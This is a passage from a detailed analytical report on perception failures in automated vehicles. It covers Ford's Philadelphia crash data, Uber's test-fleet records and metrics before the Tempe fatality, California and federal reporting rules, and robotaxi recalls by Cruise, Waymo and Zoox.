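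At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March in Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 mph hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a Toyota Prius, killing the drivers of both. The module worked in this crash and recorded data on the vehicle ahead five times a second. Ford decrypted the data at the NTSB's request.

| Time before impact | Vehicle ahead, as recorded | Recorded type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 and 1.8 s | 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right | Moving |
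| 1.6 to 0.6 s | No vehicle | Moving (default value) |
| 0.4 s | 15 m ahead, nearly in line with the Ford | Stationary |
| 0.2 s | 8 m ahead, nearly in line with the Ford | Stationary |

The NTSB concluded that the log shows two different cars, although it resembles Tempe in that an object seems to change from moving to stationary after disappearing for a second. The first car was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. Its recorded position is in the next lane, slightly beyond the Elantra. The second car was the Elantra. The module records "moving" when it has no vehicle to report.

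As far as the log shows, the failure was therefore late detection. But BlueCruise tracks many objects and the module stores only the one selected as the lead vehicle, so the software may have detected the Elantra earlier without selecting it.

The detection came too late for braking to help much. Even instant braking at 1 g from 0.4 seconds before impact would have slowed the Ford only to about 62 mph. Two seconds before impact, the Ford was 64 m from the Elantra and needed about 52 m to stop at 1 g, so the system would have had roughly 0.4 seconds to respond and still stop in time. However, the Genesis may have been blocking the view until shortly before then, and the NTSB could not establish when it changed lanes.

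The software rated its confidence in each detection from 0 to 5 and braked automatically only when the rating was 5, but it stayed at 0 until impact. The NTSB thinks that radar detected the Elantra but the camera did not, and that the software, like Tesla's in 2016, would not brake hard on radar alone. But a low-resolution image from the Ford's camera, saved 1 second before impact, shows a vehicle in the lane about 100 feet ahead. The weakness was probably in interpreting the image, as at Delray Beach.

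Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect systems of that generation to recognise a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at highway speed. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal limit of 0.08, and found that she was probably using her phone. She was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB concluded that if she had been driving at the speed limit, the collision systems would have been more likely to warn her sooner or reduce the harm.

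### How many crashes match Tempe

The table leaves out San Antonio and the crash that killed Avila, because neither has a published record of what the car detected.

| Crash | People hurt | Source of the perception data | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | One seriously injured | Cruise, through Exponent | Inconsistent detection, with an intermittent label |
| Tesla, Fontana, 2021 | One killed | Video and partial data obtained by The Wall Street Journal | Unclear |
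| Tesla, near Los Angeles, 2021 | Not stated | Anonymous hacker | Inconsistent detection between cameras |
| Tesla, Key Largo, 2019 | One killed, one severely injured | Hacker working for the plaintiffs | Detected, but no response |
| Tesla, additional poor-visibility crashes | Not stated separately | Tesla, through NHTSA | Inconsistent detection or none |
| Ford, Philadelphia, 2024 | Two killed | Ford, through the NTSB | Late detection |

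Inconsistent detection is the most common of the three failures described at the start. It occurred in San Francisco and near Los Angeles, and probably in some of the poor-visibility crashes. No record shows a car changing an object's label while keeping its history, but investigators would have little reason to report a change that did no harm. No record shows the Tempe failure either. The San Francisco crash is at most a partial match, because the woman's label and track failed together after a violent collision and Exponent found no rule like Uber's.

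The absence of a full match is weak evidence that history resets are rare, because one could have occurred in several of these crashes without appearing in the public record. Only Exponent's review follows a person's label over time, and its public copy is incomplete. Ford's module stored whether the lead vehicle was moving, but not a full history of that vehicle's label and track. NHTSA has published only one sentence about what Tesla's cars lost track of in poor visibility.

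## What Uber's own records showed before Tempe

Uber had a better chance than anyone of noticing unstable labels before they contributed to a death, because it kept the logs from its test drives and its cars often met people crossing away from crosswalks. Most of those logs remain private, so we have only a partial view of what Uber knew, from the NTSB's reports, leaked company documents and employees' accounts. According to all three, the software had trouble recognising objects and predicting their paths, but it is harder to tell whether anyone at Uber had traced that trouble to unstable labels.

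### The 37 incidents

Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the crash that killed Herzberg. According to the NTSB, another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, 25 times from behind and eight times along the side. In two more, a passing pedestrian damaged a stopped test car, and in the other two, the test car hit something.

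Once, an Uber test car struck a bent bollard in a bicycle lane that stuck out into the car's lane. The NTSB does not say whether the software had detected the bollard or how it had labelled it. Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal documents, mentions an email saying that the software could not always determine what to do when something partly blocked its lane. That would fit the bollard crash, and Herzberg was also partly in the car's lane when the software mistakenly planned to steer around her. But a history reset probably did not matter in the bollard crash, because it leaves the software with an object's current position and no speed, which is accurate for a bollard.

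The other collision began when an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane. The operator took over from the software, steered away and hit a parked car.

Unstable perception is more likely to have played a part in the 25 rear-end crashes. A car that brakes sharply for a hazard that isn't there may well be hit from behind, and a changing label can cause that kind of false detection. However, drivers also run into cars that stop normally at traffic lights, and the NTSB does not say how many of the 25 crashes followed sudden braking by the test car. Police findings don't settle this either, because they concern fault under traffic law rather than what the software perceived. For example, Tempe police found that an Uber car was not at fault when it flipped onto its side in Arizona in March 2017 (Fortune, 2018).

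### What 50,000 trips can show

By the time of the crash, Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The Tempe loop was 11.2 miles long, according to the NTSB's operations report, so those trips total about 560,000 miles if each one covered the whole loop. Operators told investigators that they "routinely" met jaywalking pedestrians, although the analysis in the NTSB's final report changes this to "occasionally". Even if only one trip in a hundred included such an encounter, the fleet would have had 500 on this route. Uber recorded no earlier collision in which a test car struck a pedestrian.

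This is weak evidence that the software predicted those people's paths correctly. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s needs about 1.8 seconds to clear the path of a car 2 m wide, allowing half a metre for the pedestrian's body. A wrong prediction leads to a collision only if the car arrives within that time and the car, the operator and the pedestrian all fail to react. Most people also wait for a gap in traffic before crossing. The software could therefore have mispredicted hundreds of crossings without any visible consequence.

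The 50,000 trips also cover many versions of the software. The crash car was running version 2018.071.3p1. If "071" is the day of the year, that version dates from 12 March, six days before the crash. Neither Uber nor the NTSB has published when Uber introduced the history reset, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the trips it affected.

### What an operator could record

Uber's cars had a tablet on which the operator could tag three kinds of event:

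- something of interest outside the car, such as a stopped school bus
- an unusual action by the software, such as a wrong reaction to a situation it should have been able to handle
- a problem with equipment inside the car.

Each tag took one or two touches. When the operator took control, the tablet also displayed two icons for 10 seconds. "Critical" was for potentially hazardous situations, and "Autonomy" was for the rest, usually cases where the software had behaved oddly. Operators were supposed to press one if they could, then report the takeover to a supervisor after pulling over or finishing the route.

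On the fatal trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, tagged the event and switched the system back on after another ten seconds. The NTSB does not say why the software disengaged.

None of these tags recorded what the software thought an object was. According to the NTSB, the tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, so an operator could only have inferred a labelling problem from the way the car drove. The NTSB also notes that Uber did not expect operators to take over just because the software had misclassified an object. If the software mislabelled someone at a safe distance, the operator might not take over and would then have nothing to tag.

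Until autumn 2017, each car had a second crew member in the passenger seat, who monitored the car's path on a laptop and annotated unexpected behaviour. According to Business Insider, this person also identified objects on the road when the car's software prompted them to. If so, Uber had a routine way of having a person identify objects that the software could not, and the answers could have shown which objects those were. The NTSB's reports do not mention these prompts, and it is unclear what happened to them when Uber moved to one operator.

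Uber told the NTSB that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person, and that using one operator per car allowed it to run more cars. But that operator had to look away from the road to tag an event. One software engineer told Business Insider that this was like looking at a phone 10 to 15% of the time. A conscientious operator might therefore have tagged less in busy traffic. An operator who was looking at a phone would have missed many events. Uber's infrequent checks of in-car video caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

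According to the NTSB's operations report, operators had to tag errors and near misses, complete a driving report and attend a debrief with a supervisor at the end of each shift. The debrief usually lasted 10 to 15 minutes. The report does not explain who read the tags, how Uber chose which ones to investigate, or whether engineers looked up the software's labels for a tagged moment. Uber regularly reviewed segments of camera video, but ordinary video does not show how the software labelled the objects in it.

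### Miles between takeovers

In March 2017, the news site Recode obtained internal figures for Uber's whole fleet. Autoblog (2017) lists the three measures the company used: miles between takeovers of any kind, miles between critical interventions, and miles between "bad experiences" such as jerks and hard braking. The table shows the rates for early March, which MyJoyOnline reprinted. Engadget's *Uber's self-driving car tests aren't going as well as planned* (2017) reports that the fleet drove 20,354 miles autonomously in the week ending 8 March. The event counts in the last column are calculated from that mileage and the rates.

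| Event | Miles between events | Events in the week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any takeover | 0.8 | About 25,400 |
| Bad experience | About 2 | About 10,200 |
| Critical intervention | 196 | About 104 |

Uber's 43 cars averaged nearly 600 takeovers each in a week, so the company could hardly have examined the log for every one. Reviewing the about 100 critical interventions would have been feasible, but the published documents do not show whether Uber checked them for changing object labels.

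The rates also varied a lot from week to week. The distance between critical interventions was 125 miles at the start of February, 50 a week later, and then 160, 115 and 196. The distance between bad experiences fell from 4.5 miles in mid-January to about 2. These swings would have made it hard to detect a change in how well the software labelled objects.

The definitions make the figures even harder to interpret. Autoblog describes a critical intervention as one that prevented more than $5,000 of damage. Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* also counts cases in which the system handed control back to the driver, which may not involve any danger. Uber told her employer, BuzzFeed News, that its total for all interventions could include routine handovers near the end of a trip.

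Anand's figures for two Arizona routes in the same period show how much the setting mattered. On Scottsdale Road, a straight multi-lane street, the cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions and 2 miles between bad experiences. On a loop at Arizona State University, they averaged 1.3 miles between interventions and 7 miles between bad experiences, and drove 449 miles that week without a critical intervention. Engadget lists unclear lane markings, missed turns and bad weather among the reasons for takeovers. It does not list unstable labels, but an operator could not have given that as a reason.

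A year later, Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona (Wakabayshi, 2018). *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* based this report on about 100 pages of company documents and two people familiar with the operation. Boing Boing (2018) misreported the target as an average that Uber had achieved. Wakabayshi also reported that the cars had trouble in construction zones and next to tall vehicles. Both problems could involve perception, but a tall truck can also block the sensors' view.

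The way Uber measured progress may also have discouraged people from creating useful records. Business Insider reports that Uber acknowledged after the crash that some of its progress metrics had created "perverse incentives". If a company judges its progress by how far its cars drive without human intervention, operators may hesitate to take over, leaving engineers fewer takeovers to investigate.

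### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing-operations group, emailed the head of the self-driving unit, its vice president of software and five other executives and lawyers. According to The Information, which obtained the email, he warned that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology.

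Fortune (2018) quotes him as writing that a car was damaged "nearly every other day" in February and that the cars shouldn't be "hitting things every 15,000 miles". According to Smart Cities Dive, he also reported that operators had to take over every one to three miles. A copy of a report from The Verge on thevergetoday (2018) adds that near misses happened as often as every 100 miles.

Miller's figures seem far too high to fit with the 37 incidents Uber recorded over about 18 months, or roughly two a month. Damage nearly every other day would mean up to 14 cases in February alone. At one hit per 15,000 miles, the estimated 560,000 miles driven on the crash route would have produced 37 hits, as many as Uber recorded at all its test sites combined.

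Much of the gap could come from what each figure counts. The 37 incidents all happened in autonomous mode. Miller blamed operators as well as the technology, so he probably included damage from manual driving. He may also have counted minor knocks, such as a wheel damaged by striking a kerb, which Uber's disciplinary rules list as low-level negligence. That kind of damage might not appear in a list of crashes. The fleet was also growing, so an average over 18 months would understate the number of incidents in the last full month of that period. Miller's two rates are consistent if the cars drove about 210,000 miles in February, roughly two and a half times their pace in March 2017.

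Differences in counting may not fully explain the discrepancy. In 33 of the 37 incidents another vehicle hit the test car, which is hard to reconcile with Miller's view that the operator or the technology was usually to blame. He also complained that Uber took two weeks to investigate one near collision properly and that it ignored another incident, in which a car mounted the sidewalk, until he raised it himself. If Uber sometimes failed to follow up incidents, it may also have left some out of the records it later gave the NTSB.

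The near misses matter more than the damage in judging whether Uber had earlier warnings. They occurred once every 100 miles, or about once for every nine trips round the Tempe loop. That is within the range of critical intervention rates in early 2017, from one every 50 miles to one every 196. The definitions may differ, but two separate sources suggest that dangerous moments were common enough to study.

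Near misses may have been so common that people stopped treating them as warnings. Packt reports that Miller wrote up a near crash in November 2017 and urged colleagues to investigate, but was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time". Packt is a secondary source, and its account of the reply comes from Miller's side of the dispute. Unlike most other accounts, Miller's email was written before Herzberg died, so hindsight cannot have influenced it. However, the rates it gives combine all causes, so they cannot be used to count the near misses that began with a wrong label, let alone a changing one.

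In December 2016, one of Uber's cars ran a red light in San Francisco. Uber blamed human error, but The New York Times later reported that the car had been driving itself. Wrongly blaming a person can hide a software fault even when the company has recorded the event.

### What employees said about perception

All seven employees who spoke to Business Insider said engineers knew at the time of the crash that the software had trouble recognising many kinds of objects, including pedestrians, or predicting their paths. Software team leaders received weekly briefings on hundreds of problems, from minor to serious. One developer said that, after the crash, colleagues blamed Herzberg and the operator "even though we all knew Perception was broken".

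In the most detailed example, several people said the cars sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for physical obstacles. One engineer said the software classified the shadows as moving objects, and the car would then stop or call for remote assistance. Sometimes the software crashed and dropped out of autonomous mode. Another recalled that the vice president of software lost his temper about the problem at a meeting to decide which faults to fix first. An Uber spokesperson denied that the cars stopped for shadows and said they stopped for actual branches in the road.

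The engineers' account is possible, but shadows are a strange problem for a car that relies heavily on lidar. Lidar supplies its own light, so a shadow on the road has no shape for it to measure. The cameras would have had to override the lidar, or some of the supposed shadows may have been low branches.

In either case, the error was roughly the opposite of the one at Tempe, where the software repeatedly treated a moving person as stationary. A short tracking history could contribute to both errors. Speeds computed just after a reset are unreliable, so a motionless object may briefly appear to move. If the software kept resetting a branch's history, it would keep returning to these early estimates. The link is only possible, because nobody has published a log of a branch incident and a poor camera image could produce the same symptom.

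The employees also said that the car could not always predict a pedestrian's path. That describes what happened at Tempe, but it doesn't identify the cause. The missing crossing goal, history resets or both could lead to such failures.

These accounts have limits because the employees were anonymous and spoke after the crash, and many were unhappy with their managers. But the NTSB's evidence supports them on one point. Two people told Business Insider that the car did not always detect objects within a couple of metres, and one developer worried about a toddler in a parking lot. According to the NTSB's automation report, Uber was not using the car's near-range cameras or ultrasonic sensors at the time of the crash, which could explain this blind spot.

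Several engineers also said that Uber did too little testing in simulation, and one called it "almost nonexistent". In simulation, engineers can replay recorded sensor data and look for changing labels even when nothing went wrong on the road. According to the NTSB's operations report, the internal audit after the crash recommended consistently requiring software to pass offline tests before Uber tried it on the road.

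### How a smoother ride could hide the problem

In November 2017, a member of Uber's product team sent a document asking engineers to think about "rider-experience metrics". The goal for a large demonstration at the end of 2018 was no more than one bad experience per ride. At the March 2017 rate of one every 2 miles, a single trip round the Tempe loop would have had five or six. Managers were also planning a ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, for around April 2018. Boing Boing, quoting The New York Times, says the Arizona team wanted the ride to go without human intervention.

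Business Insider reported that two days after the document, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They argued that sudden manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention, so it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions". A few weeks later, they restored more of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

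The email probably describes action suppression, Uber's one-second hold on emergency braking, or an earlier version of it. The NTSB does not say when Uber introduced the hold. It describes a less absolute restriction than Business Insider does, because the hold delayed hard braking but did not always prevent it.

The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the wish for a smoother ride influenced the decision. The engineers gave a safety reason, and Uber later gave the NTSB a similar one. An employee told Business Insider only that gentler responses might also produce a smoother ride. Whatever the motive, the change could have hidden some of the symptoms of unstable perception.

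Suppose the software relabels an object beside the road, predicts that it will move into the car's path, and then restores the old label 0.8 seconds later. Without the hold, the car could brake during that time. Even under Uber's old jerk limit of 5 m/s³, its deceleration would reach 5 × 0.8 = 4 m/s², and it would lose about 1.6 m/s (3.6 mph) for no visible reason. The operator would feel this and could tag it as an unusual action. Uber could also record it as a bad experience, since Engadget reports that the company detected hard decelerations automatically.

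With the one-second hold, the software would detect the same emergency but wait before reacting. The hazard would disappear within that second, and the car would drive on. In the Tempe log, the label seldom lasted much longer than a second, so the hold was long enough to cover many such changes. Uber's figures for bad experiences could therefore have improved while its labels remained just as unstable.

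The hold applied only to emergencies, so a changing label could still cause gentler, unnecessary braking. The software's logs should also have kept a record of the suppressed emergencies, since the Tempe log records when the hold began and ended. Engineers could have counted the emergencies that disappeared within a second and looked for label changes just before them. Uber made a similar measurement after the crash, when it shortened the hold in stages and checked for hard braking caused by false alarms. It has not published a count from before the crash.

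The failure at Tempe would have been hard to notice even without the hold. When the software loses a pedestrian's history and predicts that she will stand still beside the road, it detects no emergency, so there is no braking for the hold to suppress. The car continues at a steady speed, which looks like good driving until she steps in front of it. An attentive operator might take over at that point and press "Critical", but the record would look the same as a takeover for any other late reaction. A smoothness target penalises needless braking and rewards this kind of error.

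### Whether anyone had noticed the history resets

No published record from before the crash describes the software discarding an object's history when its label changed. Uber's engineers must have known about this rule, since they had written it into the software. They may have had a reasonable motive, because an object with a new label could be a different object, in which case the earlier movements would be irrelevant. It is unknown whether they had seen the rule cause a bad prediction for someone crossing the road.

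Uber may have known before the Tempe crash that its software discarded an object's history when the object's label changed. The NTSB's automation report says that Uber had planned changes to "various technical and operational areas" before the crash, and that these plans were among the reasons for the improvements in place when testing resumed in December 2018. One improvement was to keep an object's history when its label changed, but the NTSB does not say which improvements Uber had already planned. If Uber had planned this one, it probably knew about the weakness while its cars were still driving on public roads with a single operator. If engineers thought of it only after studying the Tempe log, the fault may have gone unnoticed through 50,000 trips. A dated bug report or change request could settle the question, but neither Uber nor the NTSB has published one.

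## What disengagement reports, collision reports and recalls reveal

Uber kept its logs and its operators' tags private, but companies that run automated cars must report some minor events to regulators. None of the main public report forms has a field for changing object labels. An unstable label can therefore appear in these records only if it leads to a reportable event, such as a takeover, a hard stop or a collision, and the company traces the cause and describes it precisely.

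### California's disengagement reports

Starting in 2014, California required companies with testing permits to report their disengagements every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined these as cases in which the autonomous mode was deactivated because of a detected failure or because safe operation required it.

The reports cover more than 9 million miles driven by test cars in the year to November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). But they leave out simulation, testing in other states, and driving under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. They would not have included Uber's 50,000 trips around the Tempe loop in Arizona.

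Companies usually described the cause of a disengagement in a short phrase. For several years, Waymo used categories such as "perception discrepancy" and "incorrect behavior prediction". If an operator in California had taken over to avoid hitting a pedestrian like Herzberg, whose label and path the software both got wrong, either category would have been accurate, but neither would have shown that the label had changed or that the software had discarded the pedestrian's history. "Perception discrepancy" could also refer to a failure to detect the pedestrian at all.

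Researchers who sorted the reports by cause had only the companies' descriptions. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) studied 5,328 disengagements over about 1.1 million miles of early testing and attributed 64% of them to the machine-learning systems for perception and for decision and control. That figure combines missed objects, wrong labels and poor plans. Finer categories could separate some of these, but researchers cannot recover a label change that the company left out of its description.

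### What California requires now

On 28 April 2026, California replaced these reports in what the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the most significant update to its rules since 2018. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements are routine or precautionary and have little to do with safety. Uber's figures from 2017 partly support this, since very few of its takeovers were critical interventions.

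Companies must now report each "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure" that leads a test driver to take over. The term means a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The company chooses a cause from a list that includes software, hardware, weather and the actions of other road users, and adds a plain-language description.

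The new definition could exclude the fault seen at Tempe. Uber's software reported no failure on that trip, and its engineers had written the rules that caused the history resets. If a test driver takes over because such software has mispredicted a pedestrian's path, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Under the old definition, the takeover would have counted because safe operation required it. A regulator could reply that software that keeps losing a pedestrian's path isn't driving reliably, so whether the takeover is reported depends on how broadly companies read "malfunction or degradation".

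The new reports on hard braking are more promising, since unexplained braking can be a sign of unstable perception. The California DMV requires a report when a test car in autonomous mode brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The company must state what type of object the system perceived, such as another vehicle, a vulnerable road user, an object on the road, a roadside object or "no recognized object". None of California's other routine reports requires a company to give something like a label.

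However, the report doesn't record how the label changed over time. A company could list two types of object for one event, but not when the software switched between them. The suggested categories are also broad. Pedestrians and cyclists are both vulnerable road users, so if the software kept changing its label for someone pushing a bicycle between "pedestrian" and "bicycle", the entry would not show the changes.

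The entry "No recognized object" may be the most useful. Companies report mileage every month, so the department can calculate how often a fleet brakes hard for something it cannot identify. A sudden increase after a software update would be a good reason to request the logs. The increase wouldn't identify the fault, because a false radar reflection or a plastic bag could produce the same entry.

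Companies must also give the distance to the object and the closing speed when braking began. If these were 25 m and 20 m/s, the car started braking 25 / 20 = 1.25 seconds before it would have reached the object. Many short times would suggest that the software often recognises hazards late. But the same numbers could come from a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a van or from one whose classification had been changing for four seconds.

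The threshold excludes many brief false alarms. In the earlier example of an object relabelled for 0.8 seconds, a car with Uber's old jerk limit of 5 m/s³ would reach only 4 m/s², so the event would not be reportable. If the brakes released immediately after a false alarm, the alarm would have to last about 1.5 seconds to count, because the car would take one second to reach 5 m/s² and would have to stay above it for another half second. With Uber's later limit of 20 m/s³, 0.75 seconds would be enough. Two fleets with equally unstable labels could therefore produce very different numbers of reports because one brakes more gently.

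An earlier draft of the rules would have required companies to describe everything that contributed to each braking event and what they had done about it. A company that had traced an event to an object's changing label would have had to mention it. The department removed this requirement because it would have involved a lot of manual review.

After a system failure, it can still request sensor data from the preceding 30 seconds and "camera footage with target tracking representations". This footage could show a track breaking up, and perhaps the label as well, but companies do not have to submit it routinely and can redact confidential information from the public version.

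The braking reports are also new. According to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026. Companies file braking reports under both kinds of testing permit, with or without a driver, but not for cars in deployment, meaning full commercial service.

### Federal crash reports and data recorders

Under its Standing General Order 2021-01, NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. The form has fields for facts such as the time, place, speed, injuries and what the car hit, and the company adds a narrative. It has no field for how the driving system classified or tracked the object. A company could describe this in the narrative, but it has also been able to ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential.

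In June 2025, NHTSA amended the order to give companies five days to report the more serious crashes, which they previously had to report by the next day. Waymo filed its required report five days after one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, though it had also told the regulator on the day of the crash, according to NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026). The longer deadline might give engineers time to find a perception fault before they write the report, but they still do not have to describe one. The amendment also set a $1,000 threshold for crashes that involve only property damage, which excludes some minor collisions that could serve as early warnings.

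California's collision reports now follow NHTSA's June 2025 order, and the state will keep those requirements even if NHTSA withdraws the order. California will therefore keep receiving reports, but the requirements add no information about perception.

Rules on data recorders do not fill the gap. The US standard for event data recorders covers speed, braking, airbag deployment and similar data. The UN regulation on event data recorders, which the EU applies to new cars, has a comparable list. Another UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, requires a car to record when the system was switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. None of these lists includes object labels or tracks, so a car can comply with all three rules and still leave investigators with no record of what it perceived.

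### Recalls for wrong predictions

Recalls provide better evidence, because the company has to file a report that describes the defect and lists the events that led to its decision to recall. This is called a Part 573 report, after the federal regulation that requires it. For robotaxis, the remedy is usually a software update, which the company has often installed before filing.

In March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software first detected both sections of the bus. As the bus pulled out in front of the car, its rear section hid the front one. The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed.

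In the bus crash, Cruise's software relied on a wrong prediction about something it could no longer detect. This was nearly the reverse of Uber's history reset, which discarded earlier positions that were still useful. Trackers use similar predictions to bridge short gaps in detection. Keeping an object's history through every interruption is therefore not a complete fix, because new measurements must be able to override it.

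An earlier Cruise recall is closer to Tempe in that the software wrongly predicted another road user's path. In June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left when an oncoming car approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the middle of the turn. The oncoming car went straight and hit the Cruise car. Cruise wrote in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that the lane reasonably indicated a right turn.

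The prediction that the oncoming car would turn resembles the lane goals in Uber's software, because it relied on what a vehicle in that lane ought to do. The car's speed was evidence against the prediction. A turn with a radius of 15 m at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) requires a sideways acceleration of 17.9² / 15 = 21 m/s², more than 2 g, which ordinary tyres cannot provide. The driver would have had to slow to about 25 mph first. Cruise did not report any change in the car's classification, and the police found the other driver most at fault.

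Waymo's recall over a towed pickup truck also concerned a wrong prediction. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. Two Waymo cars hit the pickup, several minutes apart. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo wrote that its software might have incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion, but left the field for the cause blank.

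One guess is that the software predicted the pickup would move in the direction it was pointing, an easy mistake with a vehicle travelling backwards at an angle. Two cars made the same error about the same pickup, which is some evidence that the software consistently misjudged it, rather than that an unstable label happened to change at a bad moment. But both cars ran the same software, so both could have been prone to relabelling such an odd shape.

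In April 2025, a robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon company, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), when a car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep going, and plan its path accordingly. Uber's software made the opposite error when it planned to steer round Herzberg as if she were stationary, although she was walking. Both plans relied on a single prediction and left too little room for error.

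### Recalls for lost or missed objects

The closest match to a lost track came a month later, when a person on an electric scooter hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the scooterist, who had minor injuries from the original collision. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox described the problem as a loss of tracking and wrote that at very low speeds the software might move the car "without continuing to detect" someone lying close to it.

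The Zoox fault was one of inconsistent detection. Zoox did not mention a change of label, and the person's position is enough to explain why the car lost track of them, since the fault affected only certain places next to the car. It was still a valuable warning, because in Cruise's October 2023 crash a robotaxi also set off after losing track of a person on the ground, and dragged her. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the recall that followed, which covered the subsystem that detects collisions.

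Waymo's recall over gates and chains is harder to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributed them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded. This wording covers a chain that the software never detected, detected intermittently, mislabeled, or identified correctly but failed to brake for. Waymo must have known more about at least some of the collisions, since it was already working on updates when NHTSA opened its investigation.

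### What NHTSA found in Zoox's braking data

In April 2024, motorcycles hit two Zoox test cars from behind within five days. In its chronology of the resulting recall, Zoox wrote that one car had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and that the other had wrongly predicted a collision with the motorcycle, which had approached quickly from behind and crossed from the left side of the lane to the right.

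NHTSA then asked Zoox for data on hard braking by its automated system, selected by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes from these data that Zoox's cars contributed to four collisions, twice as many as in the company's chronology. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. The fourth was not reportable under the federal order, so it would not have appeared in the public crash reports.

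This is good evidence that regulators can use braking data to find problems that crash reports miss, and it supports California's decision to collect such data routinely. It is weaker evidence about the effects of changing object labels. A changing label could make software predict a collision that won't happen, but so could a poor estimate of a motorcycle's speed as it moves sideways. NHTSA's published summary does not distinguish between these explanations.

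### The recalls of 2026

Most of the 2026 recalls concern whole scenes, such as construction zones or flooded roads, rather than the identity of one moving object. One recall covers Waymo cars that entered closed sections of freeway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in April in which the cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs, and seven on a single day in May in which they drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributed the May cases to the cars avoiding other hazards at the expense of the construction zone, "and/or" failing to recognise the zone, so it is unclear whether perception failed in those cases.

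Waymo finished updating the cars in June, but Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled all 4,488 of them. On the same day, it issued a second recall because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

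Two other recalls involve a fault in response and a fault in perception. In April 2026, a Waymo car detected flood water that it might not have been able to cross, but only slowed down, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox wrote that its software might fail to detect heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. Smoke is not a tracked object in the usual sense, though it could hide objects that the software needs to track.

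### How many events it took

The table gives the number of events listed for each recall and the time from the first dated event to the first updated software. It leaves out the flood and smoke recalls and those that mainly concern traffic rules.

| Recall | Events before the fix | Time to first update | Fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise, left turn, 2022 | 1 collision | 33 days | Wrong prediction |
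| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | 1 collision | 2 days | Wrong prediction |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2024 | 2 collisions | 9 days | Wrong prediction |
| Zoox, hard braking, 2025 | 4 collisions | About 3 months | Needless braking, partly from wrong prediction |
| Zoox, car in driveway, 2025 | 1 collision | 8 days | Wrong prediction |
| Waymo, gates and chains, 2025 | 16 collisions, including some during the rollout | 23 months | Detection or response |
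| Zoox, person beside car, 2025 | 1 near miss | 13 days | Inconsistent detection |
| Waymo, freeway construction, 2026 | At least 13 entries | 66 days | Recognition or priorities |

No company attributed any of these faults to a changing label. Five of the eight fixes followed only one or two events, none of them fatal. Companies can therefore find a fault in prediction or tracking from a single minor event if they look at the logs. Uber had the same kind of data before the Tempe crash, but it had far more events to examine and, by Robbie Miller's account, was slow to investigate them.

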